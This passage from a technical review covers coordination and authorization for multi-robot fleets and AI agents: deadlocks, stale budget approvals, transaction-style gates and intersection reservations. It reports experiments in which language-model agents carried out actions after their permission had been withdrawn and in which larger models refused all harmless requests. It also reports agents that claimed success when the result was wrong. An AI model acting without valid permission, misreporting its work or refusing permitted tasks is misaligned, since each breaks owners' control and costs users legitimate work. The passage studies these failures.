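In a corridor too narrow for turning, one robot has to wait outside or reverse, so the robots need a priority order. Safety and liveness don't determine which robot should go first. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of encounters in tight spaces, gives the example of an ambulance and a delivery robot. Either could go first without a collision or deadlock, but most people would want the ambulance to. A fixed priority fails if the robot that should go first breaks down, because the others keep waiting for it. A robot may also be unable to reverse because another has followed it into the corridor.

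Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, make priority a preference that circumstances can override. Their central controller handles robots on corridors that cross. For each pair it has two numbers, *q*₁₂ and *q*₂₁, and the cost that it minimizes includes a multiple of

−*b*(*q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁)(*u*₁ − *u*₂),

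where *b* is the strongest braking and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the robots' accelerations. If *q*₁₂ is larger, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to go first. In a simulation, robot 1 had this preference but failed 10 metres before the crossing, and robot 2 went ahead.

They also prove that the robots can't all stand still at the crossing with zero commands if one robot has precedence over every other and each robot's own controller proposes to accelerate from rest. Their definition of deadlock applies only until the first robot has cleared the crossing, so the proof doesn't ensure that every later robot gets through. The simulations had only two robots. If robot 1 breaks down inside the crossing, robot 2 stops safely at the edge and waits until somebody removes robot 1.

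Changing what each filter calculates can also improve liveness. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (Jankovic and Santillo, 2020) describes simulations with randomly varied conditions, in which agents had poorer liveness if their filters considered only their own commands. In one alternative, each agent estimates everyone's commands and corrects the estimates from what the others do. This performed as well as a central controller, without communication. However, a filter like this relies on its estimates, which may become invalid if a neighbour suddenly behaves differently.

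Replanning gives the robots new routes or manoeuvres. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a motion planner for groups of robots, detects a livelock when a robot's estimated distance to its goal alternately falls and rises. It then searches a wider variety of motions, so that one robot is more likely to move aside. This search takes time and may find nothing. A new plan can also create another deadlock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes loops in which reversing which robots wait for which frees one group, blocks another and eventually leads back to the original deadlock. A system that resolves deadlocks should therefore record what it has already tried.

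### When stopping is unsafe, and who may order a restart

Many fallbacks end with a stop, but stopping is safe only if the machine can stay stopped without breaking any rule that applies to it. An aeroplane can't stop in the air. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a group of aeroplanes could fly in separate circles until people intervene, and that a drone could go to the nearest emergency landing site. Circling isn't permanently safe because fuel runs out. Their F-16 model has 16 variables, but fuel isn't one of them.

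A stopped agent can also obey one safety rule while getting closer to breaking another. Phan and colleagues' rover stops to avoid obstacles, but in their power model it still uses a little charge while stopped. Without its battery rule, the rover would avoid collisions but eventually run out of power. On a road, a stopped vehicle may block a junction or the space that another vehicle needs for its fallback manoeuvre.

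After a joint stop, the agents need to check jointly that it is safe to restart, and they usually need to move in a set order. Even if each agent's own path is clear, they may recreate the conflict that stopped them if they all start at once. Two robots facing each other in a corridor, for example, would return to the same deadlock because their goals and filters haven't changed.

Sheikhi and colleagues let the decision module return control to the main controller as soon as a new plan passes. This is reasonable when the module's model includes whatever caused the stop. If a person pressed an emergency button because a child was under a robot, or a robot's brakes failed, a new plan could pass while the danger remained. In such cases, a restart should probably require a release from someone who can confirm that the cause is gone, followed by the same joint check. Waiting for people becomes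 a problem when many vehicles stop together. If the robots belong to different companies, neither company can release the other's machines, so the companies have to agree beforehand on whose robots move first.

Agents that run software also need to know what happened to the action the stop interrupted. *LoopSkill* (2026), a study of controls for coding agents, reports three runs that failed because the system had sent a message and couldn't determine whether it had arrived. The system correctly refused to resend it, since that might have produced a duplicate, but then made no further progress. The study proposes a check that returns one of four results: the message arrived, it is missing and safe to send, it is a duplicate and blocked, or its status is unknown and the agent must pause. A purchasing agent would need the same information before repeating an order after a restart.

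## Authorizations that go stale when agents share budgets and stock

A purchasing agent that restarts after a stop must also check that the money is still there, because other agents may have spent from the shared budget in the meantime. The same problem can arise without a stop, in the fraction of a second between a gate's check and the payment it allows. Budgets and stock levels are easier to protect than the position of a robot arm because they are numbers in a database, and a designer can send every change to them through one place.

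### Nine credits spent and two requests for one more

A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two of its agents each ask to pay 1 credit. The gate checks the first request, finds that 9 + 1 is within the limit, and allows it. Before that payment goes through, the gate checks the second request, reads the total as still 9, and allows it too. Both payments go through, and the team has spent 11 credits.

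The second payment relies on a stale authorization, as the robot arm's lift did. The payment example comes from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026), which uses the term "policy state" for the changing facts that justify a permission, such as money spent, stock left or approvals given.

A payment from Alice's account and a later one from Bob's can conflict if both count toward the same team total. The first payment raises the total, and the check on the second request reads it. Software that runs many operations at once usually looks for conflicts by comparing the data that the operations read and write. If it compares only the two accounts, it finds no overlap and doesn't make either payment wait. If *W*₁ is the set of policy facts that the first payment changes, and *R*₂ is the set that the second request's check reads, the two conflict whenever *W*₁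 and *R*₂ overlap, whatever accounts are involved.

Policy toolkits that evaluate each request separately can approve a payment that is no longer allowed by the time it is made. Cedar, a language for authorization rules, evaluates a request using the facts the calling program attaches and returns a decision. The program then makes the payment. Other agents can change the team's total spending between those two steps, so an approved payment can still break a limit on that total. A rule such as "no single payment above 10 credits" doesn't have this problem, because the amount is part of the request.

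A programmer can close the gap between the check and the payment by putting both in one serializable database transaction. Serializable transactions produce the same result as if they had run one at a time. Peng and Wu accept that this is correct but object that it puts the rule inside the code that moves the money. Anyone who wants to change the rule has to change that code and have it reviewed again.

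### Decisions that fit some serial order

Their definition of correct behaviour is called policy-state serializability. It covers operations that the system has finally allowed or denied, and requires that they could have happened one at a time with the same decisions, the same effects and the same final policy state. Number the operations in such an order, and let *S*ᵢ be the policy state immediately before operation *i*. The decision *d*ᵢ must then be

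*d*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ(reqᵢ, *Q*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ, reqᵢ)),

where reqᵢ is the request, *Q*ᵢ looks up the facts that the policy needs, and *P*ᵢ is the policy's answer. The next state is

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *E*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ, reqᵢ) if *d*ᵢ is "allow", and *S*ᵢ₊₁ = *S*ᵢ if it is "deny",

where *E*ᵢ is the change that the action makes.

The two payments fail this test because whichever comes first takes the total from 9 to 10, and the policy would then deny the other.

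The order must also respect real time, so an operation that finished before another began must come first in it. Suppose a manager lowers the limit to 9 credits at noon, and at 12:05 an agent spends a tenth credit under the old limit. Without the real-time condition, an auditor could justify the payment by listing it before the manager's change. Operations that overlap may go in either order.

Under this definition, a permission can remain valid even if the facts change between the check and the payment. If the team had spent only 3 credits at the time of the check and another payment then raised the total to 4, the policy would still have allowed the original payment, so the permission would still be valid.

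### How MasuGate protects a check and its effect

Peng and Wu built a prototype called MasuGate, which sits between the agents and the database. Policy authors write rules in a small language without loops, and the rules can look up facts only through functions the database's owner has registered. For each function and each action, the owner declares scopes, which are names for the parts of the policy state involved. For example, the owner would declare the scope "team-budget:research" for both the function that reads a research team's spending and the action that makes a transfer.

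MasuGate handles a request in five steps:

1. It works out which scopes the rule will read and which the action will read or change.
2. It locks those scopes, so that any other operation that needs one of them has to wait.
3. It evaluates the rule on the current facts.
4. If the rule allows the payment, it commits the payment and the new total together. Otherwise it denies the request or escalates it to a person.
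5. It records the facts it read, the decision and the effect.

The agent gets a result but never a permission it could use later. In the example, both requests need the team's budget scope, so the second waits until the total is 10. MasuGate then denies it. Meanwhile, another team's payment can go ahead because it has a different scope.

Peng and Wu prove that this procedure gives policy-state serializability if the declared scopes cover everything the rule reads and everything the action reads or changes. If the owner omits a necessary scope, the guarantee no longer holds, and MasuGate cannot detect the omission because it relies on the owner's declarations. Declaring unnecessary scopes only slows the procedure.

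Keeping the rules apart from the payment code made them easier to change. Five changes, such as adding a limit for each agent, required editing 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code in MasuGate. With the rules inside the payment code, all 22 edited lines were in trusted code.

### Keeping an approval valid while a person decides

MasuGate can lock a scope for the moment it takes to check and pay, but a person may take hours to decide. Suppose the team has spent 9 credits when one agent's 1-credit payment goes to a manager for approval. While the manager considers it, a second agent pays 1 credit. If the manager then approves the first payment and the system treats this stale approval as permission to pay, the total reaches 11.

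A global lock prevents an authorization from going stale by stopping every other operation until the manager answers. Revalidation lets other operations continue and evaluates the rule again after the approval arrives. Total spending stays within the limit, but the system denies a payment that the manager has just approved.

A hold freezes only the scopes that the pending payment needs, so the second agent waits while other teams carry on. A reservation subtracts the pending credit from the amount available to everyone else. The second agent is refused immediately because no credit is left. If the manager rejects the pending payment, the credit returns to the budget. If 3 credits were free instead of 1, the second agent could pay immediately under a reservation but would still have to wait under a hold.

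Peng and Wu tested these methods with 64 clients sending transfers for up to 64 teams. One transfer in ten waited 1 second for a simulated approval while other transfers competed for the same budgets. The last two columns give the share of unrelated transfers that went through during that second.

| Method | Competing transfer | Pending approvals lost | Unrelated transfers, 8 teams | Unrelated transfers, 64 teams |
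|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock throughout | Waits | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, released and rechecked | Goes first | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate, revalidation | Goes first | 100% | 100% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, hold | Waits | 0% | 100% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reservation | Refused at once | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

Revalidation lost every approval because the test always had a competitor use up the budget first. It would lose fewer with less competition. Holds and reservations preserved every approval even with 64 teams, though they let little unrelated work through at that scale. Peng and Wu attribute that slowness to queueing and database overhead in the prototype.

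Reservations work for quantities, such as money, stock or electrical power. A fact such as "this supplier has passed its security check" has no amount to set aside, so a designer must choose between a hold and revalidation. Holds and reservations both tie up capacity until the reviewer answers, which may take a long time if the reviewer is overloaded. A deployment can let old requests expire, but then the agent has to ask again.

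### What the tests found and what the protection costs

In the simplest stress test, 256 requests competed for a budget that could cover 50 transfers. A program that checked without coordination committed an average of 79.4 transfers over five runs, and the same setup with Cedar committed 80.8. A global lock, a hand-written transaction and both versions of MasuGate each committed exactly 50.

To measure throughput, Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers from 32 clients over 16 scopes, with enough money to cover every transfer. When the protected step contained no extra work, MasuGate with revalidation completed 88.9 transfers per second and a global lock completed about 102. With 10 milliseconds of work in that step, the global lock fell to 52.7 because only one transfer could run the step at a time, while MasuGate fell only to 86.4. A hand-written transaction reached about 93. Reservations were slower,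 at about 64, because they required extra bookkeeping.

If each of the 32 clients waited for an answer before sending its next request, a rate of 88.9 transfers per second means each request took about a third of a second. That is fast enough for approving an order or the start of a lift, but much too slow for a filter that corrects a robot's speed many times a second.

The largest test simulated 256 purchases. Each purchase involved choosing an item, checking the agent's daily cost limit, the team's budget, the stock and any approval needed, and then placing the order. A delay of 50 milliseconds for "reasoning", or 1 second for approval, separated the check from the order. Demand was concentrated on a team that had room for only one more order. The test included two existing governance tools, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The figures are averages over five runs.

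| System | Orders committed | Valid orders | Stale authorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate, either version | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

The cost guard in Microsoft's toolkit checks and charges an agent's daily cost in one step, and no agent exceeded its daily limit. Team budgets and stock had no such protection, and every run ended with one team and one item in violation of the rules. MasuGate with revalidation lost no pending approvals in this test, but it created only 4.4 per run, compared with 13.8 for reservations.

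The comparison applies to the tools as Peng and Wu connected them, with decisions on budgets and stock made before the database wrote anything. An integrator could have closed the gap with either tool by putting those checks and the writes into one transaction. The workload was a script with no language model, which let the researchers control how often requests collided. As a result, the averages don't indicate how often real purchasing agents would overspend.

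### Transactions that cover a whole task

MasuGate protects one action at a time. Three other systems from 2026 apply ideas from database transactions to longer stretches of an agent's work.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. Atomix therefore runs reversible actions immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, money transfers and physical actions, until the whole group of actions is ready to become final. Until then, it tells the agent only that these actions are in a queue.

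To decide when a group is ready, Atomix first seals it, after which the agent can add nothing more. Every group has a position *e* in a common sequence, and every resource *r* has a marker, called a frontier, for how far earlier work on it has finished. The group becomes final only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it has read or changed.

Atomix sent no emails in 500 trials in which a task failed and its email should not have gone out. A method that relied on undoing actions afterwards sent 400. When email was deliberately misclassified, Atomix sent 300.

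They also had four agents cancel and modify the same orders. Locking only during each call allowed 4.91 conflicts per run, because an agent could read an order, release the lock, and then write according to an outdated plan. There were no conflicts with Atomix or with a lock that covered each agent's whole workflow, but the workflow lock kept agents waiting for 112 milliseconds on average. Atomix had no recorded waiting time, but that measure excludes the work it repeats when it aborts and retries a group whose facts have changed.

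Retries can waste a lot of work when agents think for minutes between reading and writing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflict between two such agents on a real computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every program running a faulty version of some software. Another had to copy one of those programs for a trial release. The first agent listed the programs to repair before the copy existed, and the second made the copy before the repair, so the copy kept the faulty version even though both agents reported success. As with Alice's and Bob's accounts, the agents never wrote to the same object.

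CoAgent fixes an order for the agents at the start and lets them work at the same time. When one agent changes something that another has already read, the system notifies the second agent, which uses its language model to check whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the affected steps. If changes happen in the wrong order, the system undoes them using inverse operations that each tool registers in advance, then reapplies them. Across ten workloads with frequent conflicts, agents worked 1.4 times as fast as when they ran one after another, and were correct nearly as often. Conventional locking gained only 4% in speed and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Aborting and starting again was slower than running the agents one after another. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed.

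The speed depends on trusting the agent's judgement. Lyu and colleagues report that in 5% of trials, agents using an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered. That error rate may be tolerable for software that people will test before use, but it is high for a safety gate.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that builds up within a single task. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, writes a summary and posts it to a chat channel. Each step is routine, but together they may publish the key. Cordon makes file changes in a private copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and tracks which results came from which. It releases everything only after checking the task as a whole. In the researchers' test, it stopped all 45 harmful workflows, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences. Two agents drawing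 on one budget pose a different problem, but both problems arise because a gate checks each action separately.

### Approvals that change after the agent has read them

An approval can also become invalid without anyone spending money, if the approver withdraws it or the thing approved changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a monitor called CommitGuard, later renamed CommitGate, that checks four conditions immediately before an action takes lasting effect: the evidence for the permission is still current, all prerequisite steps have finished, the permission names exactly this action and target, and nobody has cancelled the plan that the action belongs to.

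The first experiment used 54 tasks, each run once normally and four times with a change that could invalidate the permission. The agent reached the visible goal in 262 of 270 runs, but in 207 of them it acted after its permission had failed. A revised version of the paper attributes these figures to one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted even though it could see a warning that the permission was invalid. Four larger models rarely did so, but they also refused many harmless actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused all 54 of the normal ones.

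The larger models did much worse when nobody told them that an approval had changed. In 36 runs per model, an owner silently withdrew an approval or changed one of its conditions during the task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of these tasks without valid permission, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice of the change, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. When Sonnet instead had a tool for looking up the current status, it still completed 22 without valid permission. Telling agents about changes helps, but an approver can withdraw after the agent last checks, so the final check has to happen where the action takes effect.

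That check also has to happen in the same indivisible step as the action. Santos-Grueiro tested a system that kept approvals in one service and work tickets in another. A program that rechecked both services still changed the ticket without permission whenever the approval was withdrawn after the recheck. To fix this, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, with an expiry time. The ticket service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step as it changes the ticket. The tradeoff is that a reservation already issued stays valid until it expires, even if the approver withdraws approval.

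Strict checks of this kind can refuse actions unnecessarily. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, only one succeeded, because each permission named the ticket's current version and the first change created a new one. Some of the other changes might have been harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes a guard called ATR that distinguishes a new version from a change that would alter the decision, and rechecks selectively so that safe actions can go ahead. Policy-state serializability also allows for harmless changes, since it requires only that the policy would still give the same answer.

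### Reserving before a machine moves

A database can carry out a check and a payment as one step and discard both if anything goes wrong. This isn't possible with a robot's lift, which begins when the controller receives the command and lasts several seconds. If the gate checks the power supply only beforehand, another arm may start drawing power before the lift begins. If it checks afterwards, the load is already in the air, and CoAgent's registered inverse can't undo a drop.

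The gate therefore has to reserve what the action needs before it sends the command. For the two arms on a 5-kilowatt supply, the left gate would first reserve 3 kilowatts, the most its arm may draw. Only 2 would remain, so the right gate couldn't reserve 3 for its own lift. It would wait, or lower its arm's limit to 2 kilowatts and do a lighter job. Unlike a shared meter, reservations prevent the overload, provided that one component handles requests one at a time and subtracts each reservation from the remaining power. Fleet coordinators reserve corridors and floor space in the same way.

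Peng and Wu outline a procedure for actions outside the database but have not built it. The gate would reserve the capacity, store a lasting record of the intended action with an identification number, send the command, and then settle the reservation according to the outcome. If an agent orders the last motor in stock, a confirmed order uses up the reservation and a failed one releases it. If no answer comes back, the gate quarantines the reservation so that nobody else can take the motor until someone finds out what happened. If the receiving system recognizes the identification number, a repeated message will not produce a second order.

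Power needs slightly different treatment from stock because it becomes available again when the arm finishes. A permission to start a lift can expire, but the power must stay reserved for as long as the arm might be drawing it. If the reservation lapsed after 10 seconds and the lift took 12, the other arm could start in the last two seconds and overload the supply. If an arm stops communicating, its reservation should therefore remain until a sensor or a person confirms that it has stopped drawing power.

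### When something bypasses the gate

Like Qin and colleagues' gate for a single robot, all these systems keep their guarantees only if nothing can bypass them, which security engineers call complete mediation. For MasuGate, this means that every change to the policy state must go through the gate, as well as every action by an agent. Suppose an accountant's script pays 1 credit directly from the database after MasuGate has read a total of 9 but before it commits an agent's payment. The team again spends 11 credits, and no serial order can explain the decision. If the script also fails to update the team's total, every later check uses a wrong total, while the audit record shows a series of correct decisions.

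If an agent bypasses MasuGate, the gate would still limit each payment that passes through it, because that rule needs no shared facts. But its guarantee for the team's total would fail for every agent, including those that follow the rules. Atomix has the same weakness, because it can't hold back an email that an agent sends through another program, or wait for work it doesn't know about. An incomplete declaration has much the same effect as a bypass. When Mohammadi and colleagues declared scopes that were too narrow, they counted 66 rule violations in 200 trials.

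Physical conditions can also change without any request. A worker may take the last motor off the shelf, or a fault may reduce the power to both arms. Reservations don't prevent this because they bind only the agents that have to request them. A warehouse therefore still needs regular stock counts, and the arms still need a power supply monitor and a fallback that can lower a load safely when the power drops.

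## Fleet coordinators: task locks, reservations and changes of mode

A gate can reserve power by subtracting it from a total, because kilowatts are interchangeable. Floor space is harder to reserve. Two robots can use the same crossing at different times, so a reservation has to specify both a place and a period. In a fleet, these reservations are usually handled by a coordinator, a component that monitors several agents and orders, grants or withholds their actions.

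A robot's own gate relies on the robot's sensors, so it can stop the robot when another one appears in front of it. But it can't detect that a second robot has already left to fetch the same pallet, or that a third is about to enter the aisle from the far end. A coordinator keeps records of tasks, places and permissions for the whole fleet, so it can prevent such conflicts before the robots meet. The robots still need their own gates, because a coordinator's information arrives late and leaves out anything nobody has reported, such as a person in the aisle.

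### Reserving a crossing

The idea of reserving space and time comes from road traffic. *Multiagent Traffic Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2004) proposed it for junctions used by self-driving cars, and *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) developed it in detail.

Each junction has a manager. An approaching car sends it a request with the car's arrival time, speed, size and ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the crossing to find which tiles the car would cover at each moment. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which fixes the start time, the lanes and the car's acceleration inside the junction. A car may not enter without a confirmation.

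Suppose car A has reserved a tile from 10.4 to 10.9 seconds on the manager's clock, and the manager keeps 0.3 seconds between cars. Car B requests a crossing that would bring it onto the tile at 11.0 seconds. The manager rejects the request because B would arrive only 0.1 seconds after A leaves. B slows down, sends a new request to reach the tile at 11.3 seconds, and gets its reservation.

If A finds that it will be late, it cancels and asks for another time. If it is already too close to stop, it has to rely on the buffer. Dresner and Stone prefer a buffer measured in time because the distance it protects grows with speed. A buffer of 0.3 seconds covers 4.5 metres at 15 metres per second, but only 0.9 metres at 3 metres per second. They add a small fixed margin for steering errors. Tiles at the edge of the junction get a longer buffer, since a fast car could otherwise leave the junction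 right behind one that has just turned slowly into the same lane. After crossing, the car sends the manager a message, and the manager deletes the reservation.

Lost messages can't cause a collision, because a car that receives no message has no permission to enter. A breakdown inside the junction is more dangerous. The manager reserves tiles for fixed times, so if A stalls, its tiles become available on schedule while A is still standing on them. The manager can order an emergency stop, but first it has to detect the breakdown. A coordinator could instead keep the tiles closed until the vehicle reports that it has left, but then one vehicle with a broken radio could keep the junction closed.

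Dresner and Stone's early versions also got stuck. When cars had to keep a constant speed inside the junction, each slowdown carried over to the cars behind, and traffic crossed more and more slowly until it deadlocked. They fixed this by letting cars accelerate while crossing. In another case, the first car in a queue couldn't get a reservation because cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, had already reserved the space it needed. The manager now estimates each car's distance from the junction as

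*v*(*t*ₐ − *t*),

where *v* is the planned arrival speed, *t*ₐ the planned arrival time and *t* the current time. Once it has rejected a request, it refuses cars in the same lane with a larger estimated distance until it grants one. A car standing at the line has an estimate of zero, so nobody behind it can reserve first.

According to *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), Dresner and Stone's simulations showed much shorter delays than traffic lights when traffic was balanced and every vehicle was autonomous. Their intersection manager serves requests in the order they arrive. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey, found that most later research uses the same rule, although some systems minimize total delay, favour the longest queue or hold auctions. Any of these rules can be safe, because the conflict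 check is separate from the choice of which vehicle goes first.

### How warehouse robots ask for space

Warehouses already have a common interface for this kind of coordination, VDA 5050, which the German automotive industry association (VDA) publishes with the engineering association VDMA. The current specification, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026), defines the messages between one coordinator, called the fleet control, and robots from any manufacturer. Version 3.0 is the first to account for robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA's release announcement (2026).

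The fleet control sends each robot a route made of points and the connections between them. It releases the first part, called the base, and the robot may drive only that far. The rest, called the horizon, is a plan that the fleet control can still change. If no extension arrives in time, the robot stops at the last released point.

The fleet control can't take back a released stretch by changing the route. Messages over a wireless network may get lost, so it has to assume that the robot has already driven the whole base. It can send a cancellation, but the specification treats this as unreliable too. The fleet control therefore can't safely assign any released part of the route to another robot until the first one reports having passed it.

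The fleet control can define a release zone, which robots need explicit permission to enter. A robot has to request access even if its base already runs through the zone. The fleet control can grant, reject or queue the request, and it can set a time limit on a grant. If the grant expires or the fleet control revokes it while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or evacuates, depending on the rule for that zone. If the zone has no such rule, the robot stops and reports an error.

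Stopping in a narrow aisle may be the wrong choice because the robot then blocks space that others need. A robot may also still be inside a zone after its grant expires. The specification requires the fleet control to treat a revoked grant as valid until the robot acknowledges the change, but the robot can do so while still inside. It is safer for the fleet control to wait until the robot's reported position is outside the zone before admitting another robot.

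A robot that needs several overlapping zones must have permission for all of them before it enters, so that it doesn't block the first while waiting for the second. But if two robots both need zones 1 and 2, and each holds a grant for a different one, they will wait for each other outside. VDA expects the fleet control to detect and resolve such deadlocks, but leaves the method to the developer.

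The specification also sets no safety requirements, and using it is voluntary. It doesn't cover messages between two fleet controls, so the two delivery companies could both adopt it and still have no way to settle whose robot crosses first. Nor does it cover remote driving by a person, a common fallback for a stuck robot. Wagner, Toenning and colleagues point out this gap in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* and propose an extension to fill it.

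### Checking a change before it enters the shared record

A factory robot may have a clear path to a workstation but arrive before the parts do, or with too little charge to finish the job. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator that checks these conditions before it assigns work.

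The fleet coordinator keeps two records. The first is a set of task trees, in which large jobs such as assembly branch into smaller ones. Each task lists what must happen before it, what it produces, and which robots, resources and places it needs. The second, called a blackboard, is shared and lists the robots' positions and charge, the locks on workstations and aisles, the work already committed and any temporary restrictions.

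The coordinator uses these two records to map how tasks in different branches depend on one another. For example, two tasks may have to happen in a fixed order or at the same time, or they may need the same workstation. The coordinator recalculates the map whenever it makes a decision and never stores it, so the map can't become inconsistent with the records.

Any program, including a language model, may propose an assignment, a delay or a repair, but none may write to the committed record. The coordinator first runs a fixed set of checks on task order, the robots' abilities, remaining energy, timing, locks and the limits on repairs. If a proposal passes them all, the coordinator updates both records in a single step. If no proposal passes, it commits nothing new and existing work continues.

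The lock check compares periods of use. If two tasks need the same workstation, they conflict when

max(*s*₁, *s*₂) < min(*e*₁, *e*₂),

where *s* and *e* are each task's predicted start and end. A job from minute 0 to minute 5 rules out another from minute 4 to minute 8, since 4 is less than 5. A job that starts at exactly minute 5 passes. This formula has no buffer like Dresner and Stone's, so the predictions themselves have to allow for a job that overruns.

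When something goes wrong, the coordinator repairs only the part of the schedule that the problem affects. Suppose a robot that collects parts breaks down. The coordinator follows the strict dependencies from its task to the assembly job that needs the parts, and then to the inspection that follows. It may reschedule those three tasks, but it may not change an unrelated shipment, a finished job or an active safety hold. If it finds no valid repair, it marks the affected branch as blocked. In a factory where almost every task depends on the others, one problem could affect nearly the whole schedule.

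### How the mission checks performed in simulation

Tang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, running each method five times. They compared it with a fixed task plan, two assignment methods that they rebuilt for the simulator (DART-DAG and LiP-LP), and two reduced versions of their own system. One reduced version had a simpler shared record, and the other replanned all unprotected work after a problem. Audited completion is the share of tasks completed, minus penalties for violations. The other columns give averages per run.

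| Method | Audited completion | Invalid commitments | Lock violations | Disruptions of other work | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.76 s |
| Simpler shared record | 93.1% | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.99 s |
| Replanning everything | 77.5% | 1.4 | 0 | 42.2 | 11.51 s |
| DART-DAG | 55.0% | 200.4 | 222.0 | 0 | 0.03 s |
| LiP-LP | 55.0% | 132.6 | 157.4 | 0 | 0.02 s |
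| Fixed task plan | 17.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.72 s |

Every method except the fixed plan finished all the tasks, so the differences in score among those five come entirely from the penalties. DART-DAG and LiP-LP scored 55.0% in every run despite very different numbers of violations, which suggests that the penalty has a maximum. Tang and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying such a system report the raw counts.

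The zeros for the full system are also less impressive than they look. The system refuses proposals that break much the same rules the audit checks, so zero violations mainly confirms that the program does what its designers intended. It is more useful to know whether the refusals held up the work, and apparently they didn't. In 30 simulated runs of a construction site with 12 robots, the full system finished 92.1% of tasks, practically the same as the version with the simpler record, while DART-DAG finished 78.4%. With 20 robots, the full system finished 89.8% and DART-DAG 59.5%.

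Removing the check from the smaller construction scenario led to 26.7 invalid commitments per run. Removing the ability to repair the task trees left 42.5 tasks abandoned. The benefit of limiting repairs varied much more. Replanning everything caused 154.7 disruptions per run with 12 robots but only 2.0 with 20. With 20 robots, audited completion was also almost the same as the full system's.

All these checks depend on the shared record being accurate or erring toward caution. For instance, the recorded charge must be no higher than the real charge, and the list of locks must include every active reservation. The simulator didn't model faulty motors, position errors or weak wireless links, any of which could make conditions look safer in the record than they are. Tang and colleagues claim only that the recorded rules hold. They leave collision avoidance to the robots' own controllers and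 don't guarantee that the mission will ever finish.

### Gears for each arm and states for the team

A coordinator can also change how much freedom an agent has. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) gives each agent five execution gears, abbreviated obs, sug, plan, exec and int. The first four presumably stand for observing, suggesting, planning and executing. The abstract doesn't define the fifth. If so, a robot arm in the planning gear could work out a movement but not carry it out.

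Four governance states above the gears, called stable, meta, assisted and regulated, describe how far the system may run itself. They come from an earlier framework, *Intelligence as Managed Autonomy*, in which an agent should notice when its reasoning has become unreliable, suspend it, try to recover and finally give up control. Ramaswamy and Wang use operational evidence to choose the governance state, and the gears then determine what each agent may do. For groups, they add consensus gating, which makes permission depend on agreement among agents. How many faulty voters this agreement can tolerate is a separate problem.

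They tested this in a simulated assembly cell with three UR5 arms, a common industrial model. They based the size of the faults on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's measurements of how arm accuracy declines. Over 10,000 randomized episodes, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times as fast.

The abstract doesn't state what the baseline could observe, so the comparison means little. If the baseline had monitored one arm perfectly and faults were spread evenly over all three, it would still have detected about 33% of them. A rate of 2.1% suggests that it had no access to the relevant signal, or that its alarm threshold was far too high for these faults. A gate can easily miss problems that its inputs don't cover. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), for example, a safety check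 on a two-armed task read only the first robot's position, so it missed test commands that drove the second arm out of bounds.

A fairer baseline would give one ordinary monitor the signals from all three arms. If it also detected nearly everything, the improvement would come from the extra sensors rather than from gears or consensus. The abstract doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would have a 100% detection rate. The speed comparison may also be weak, because the baseline detects so little that there are few detections to time.

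Ramaswamy and Wang also claim zero collisions "under the stated assumptions", but the abstract doesn't list them. A proof for arms whose accuracy declines would need at least a limit on how far an arm can be from its reported position. It would probably also need every arm to obey its gear and every stop order to arrive in time. The claim applies only to the model until somebody checks those conditions on a real cell.

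Changing modes can itself create a danger. If two arms are holding a panel and one switches from executing to planning, it stops while the other keeps pulling. The coordinator therefore has to switch both arms together, as Phan and colleagues' rover switches its navigation whenever its mission planner switches.

### What stops when the coordinator stops

Dresner and Stone put a separate manager at each junction because a single computer for all traffic would need enormous computing power and could stop all of it by failing. Most fleets face a similar choice between one central coordinator, several regional ones, or none, in which case the robots settle conflicts among themselves.

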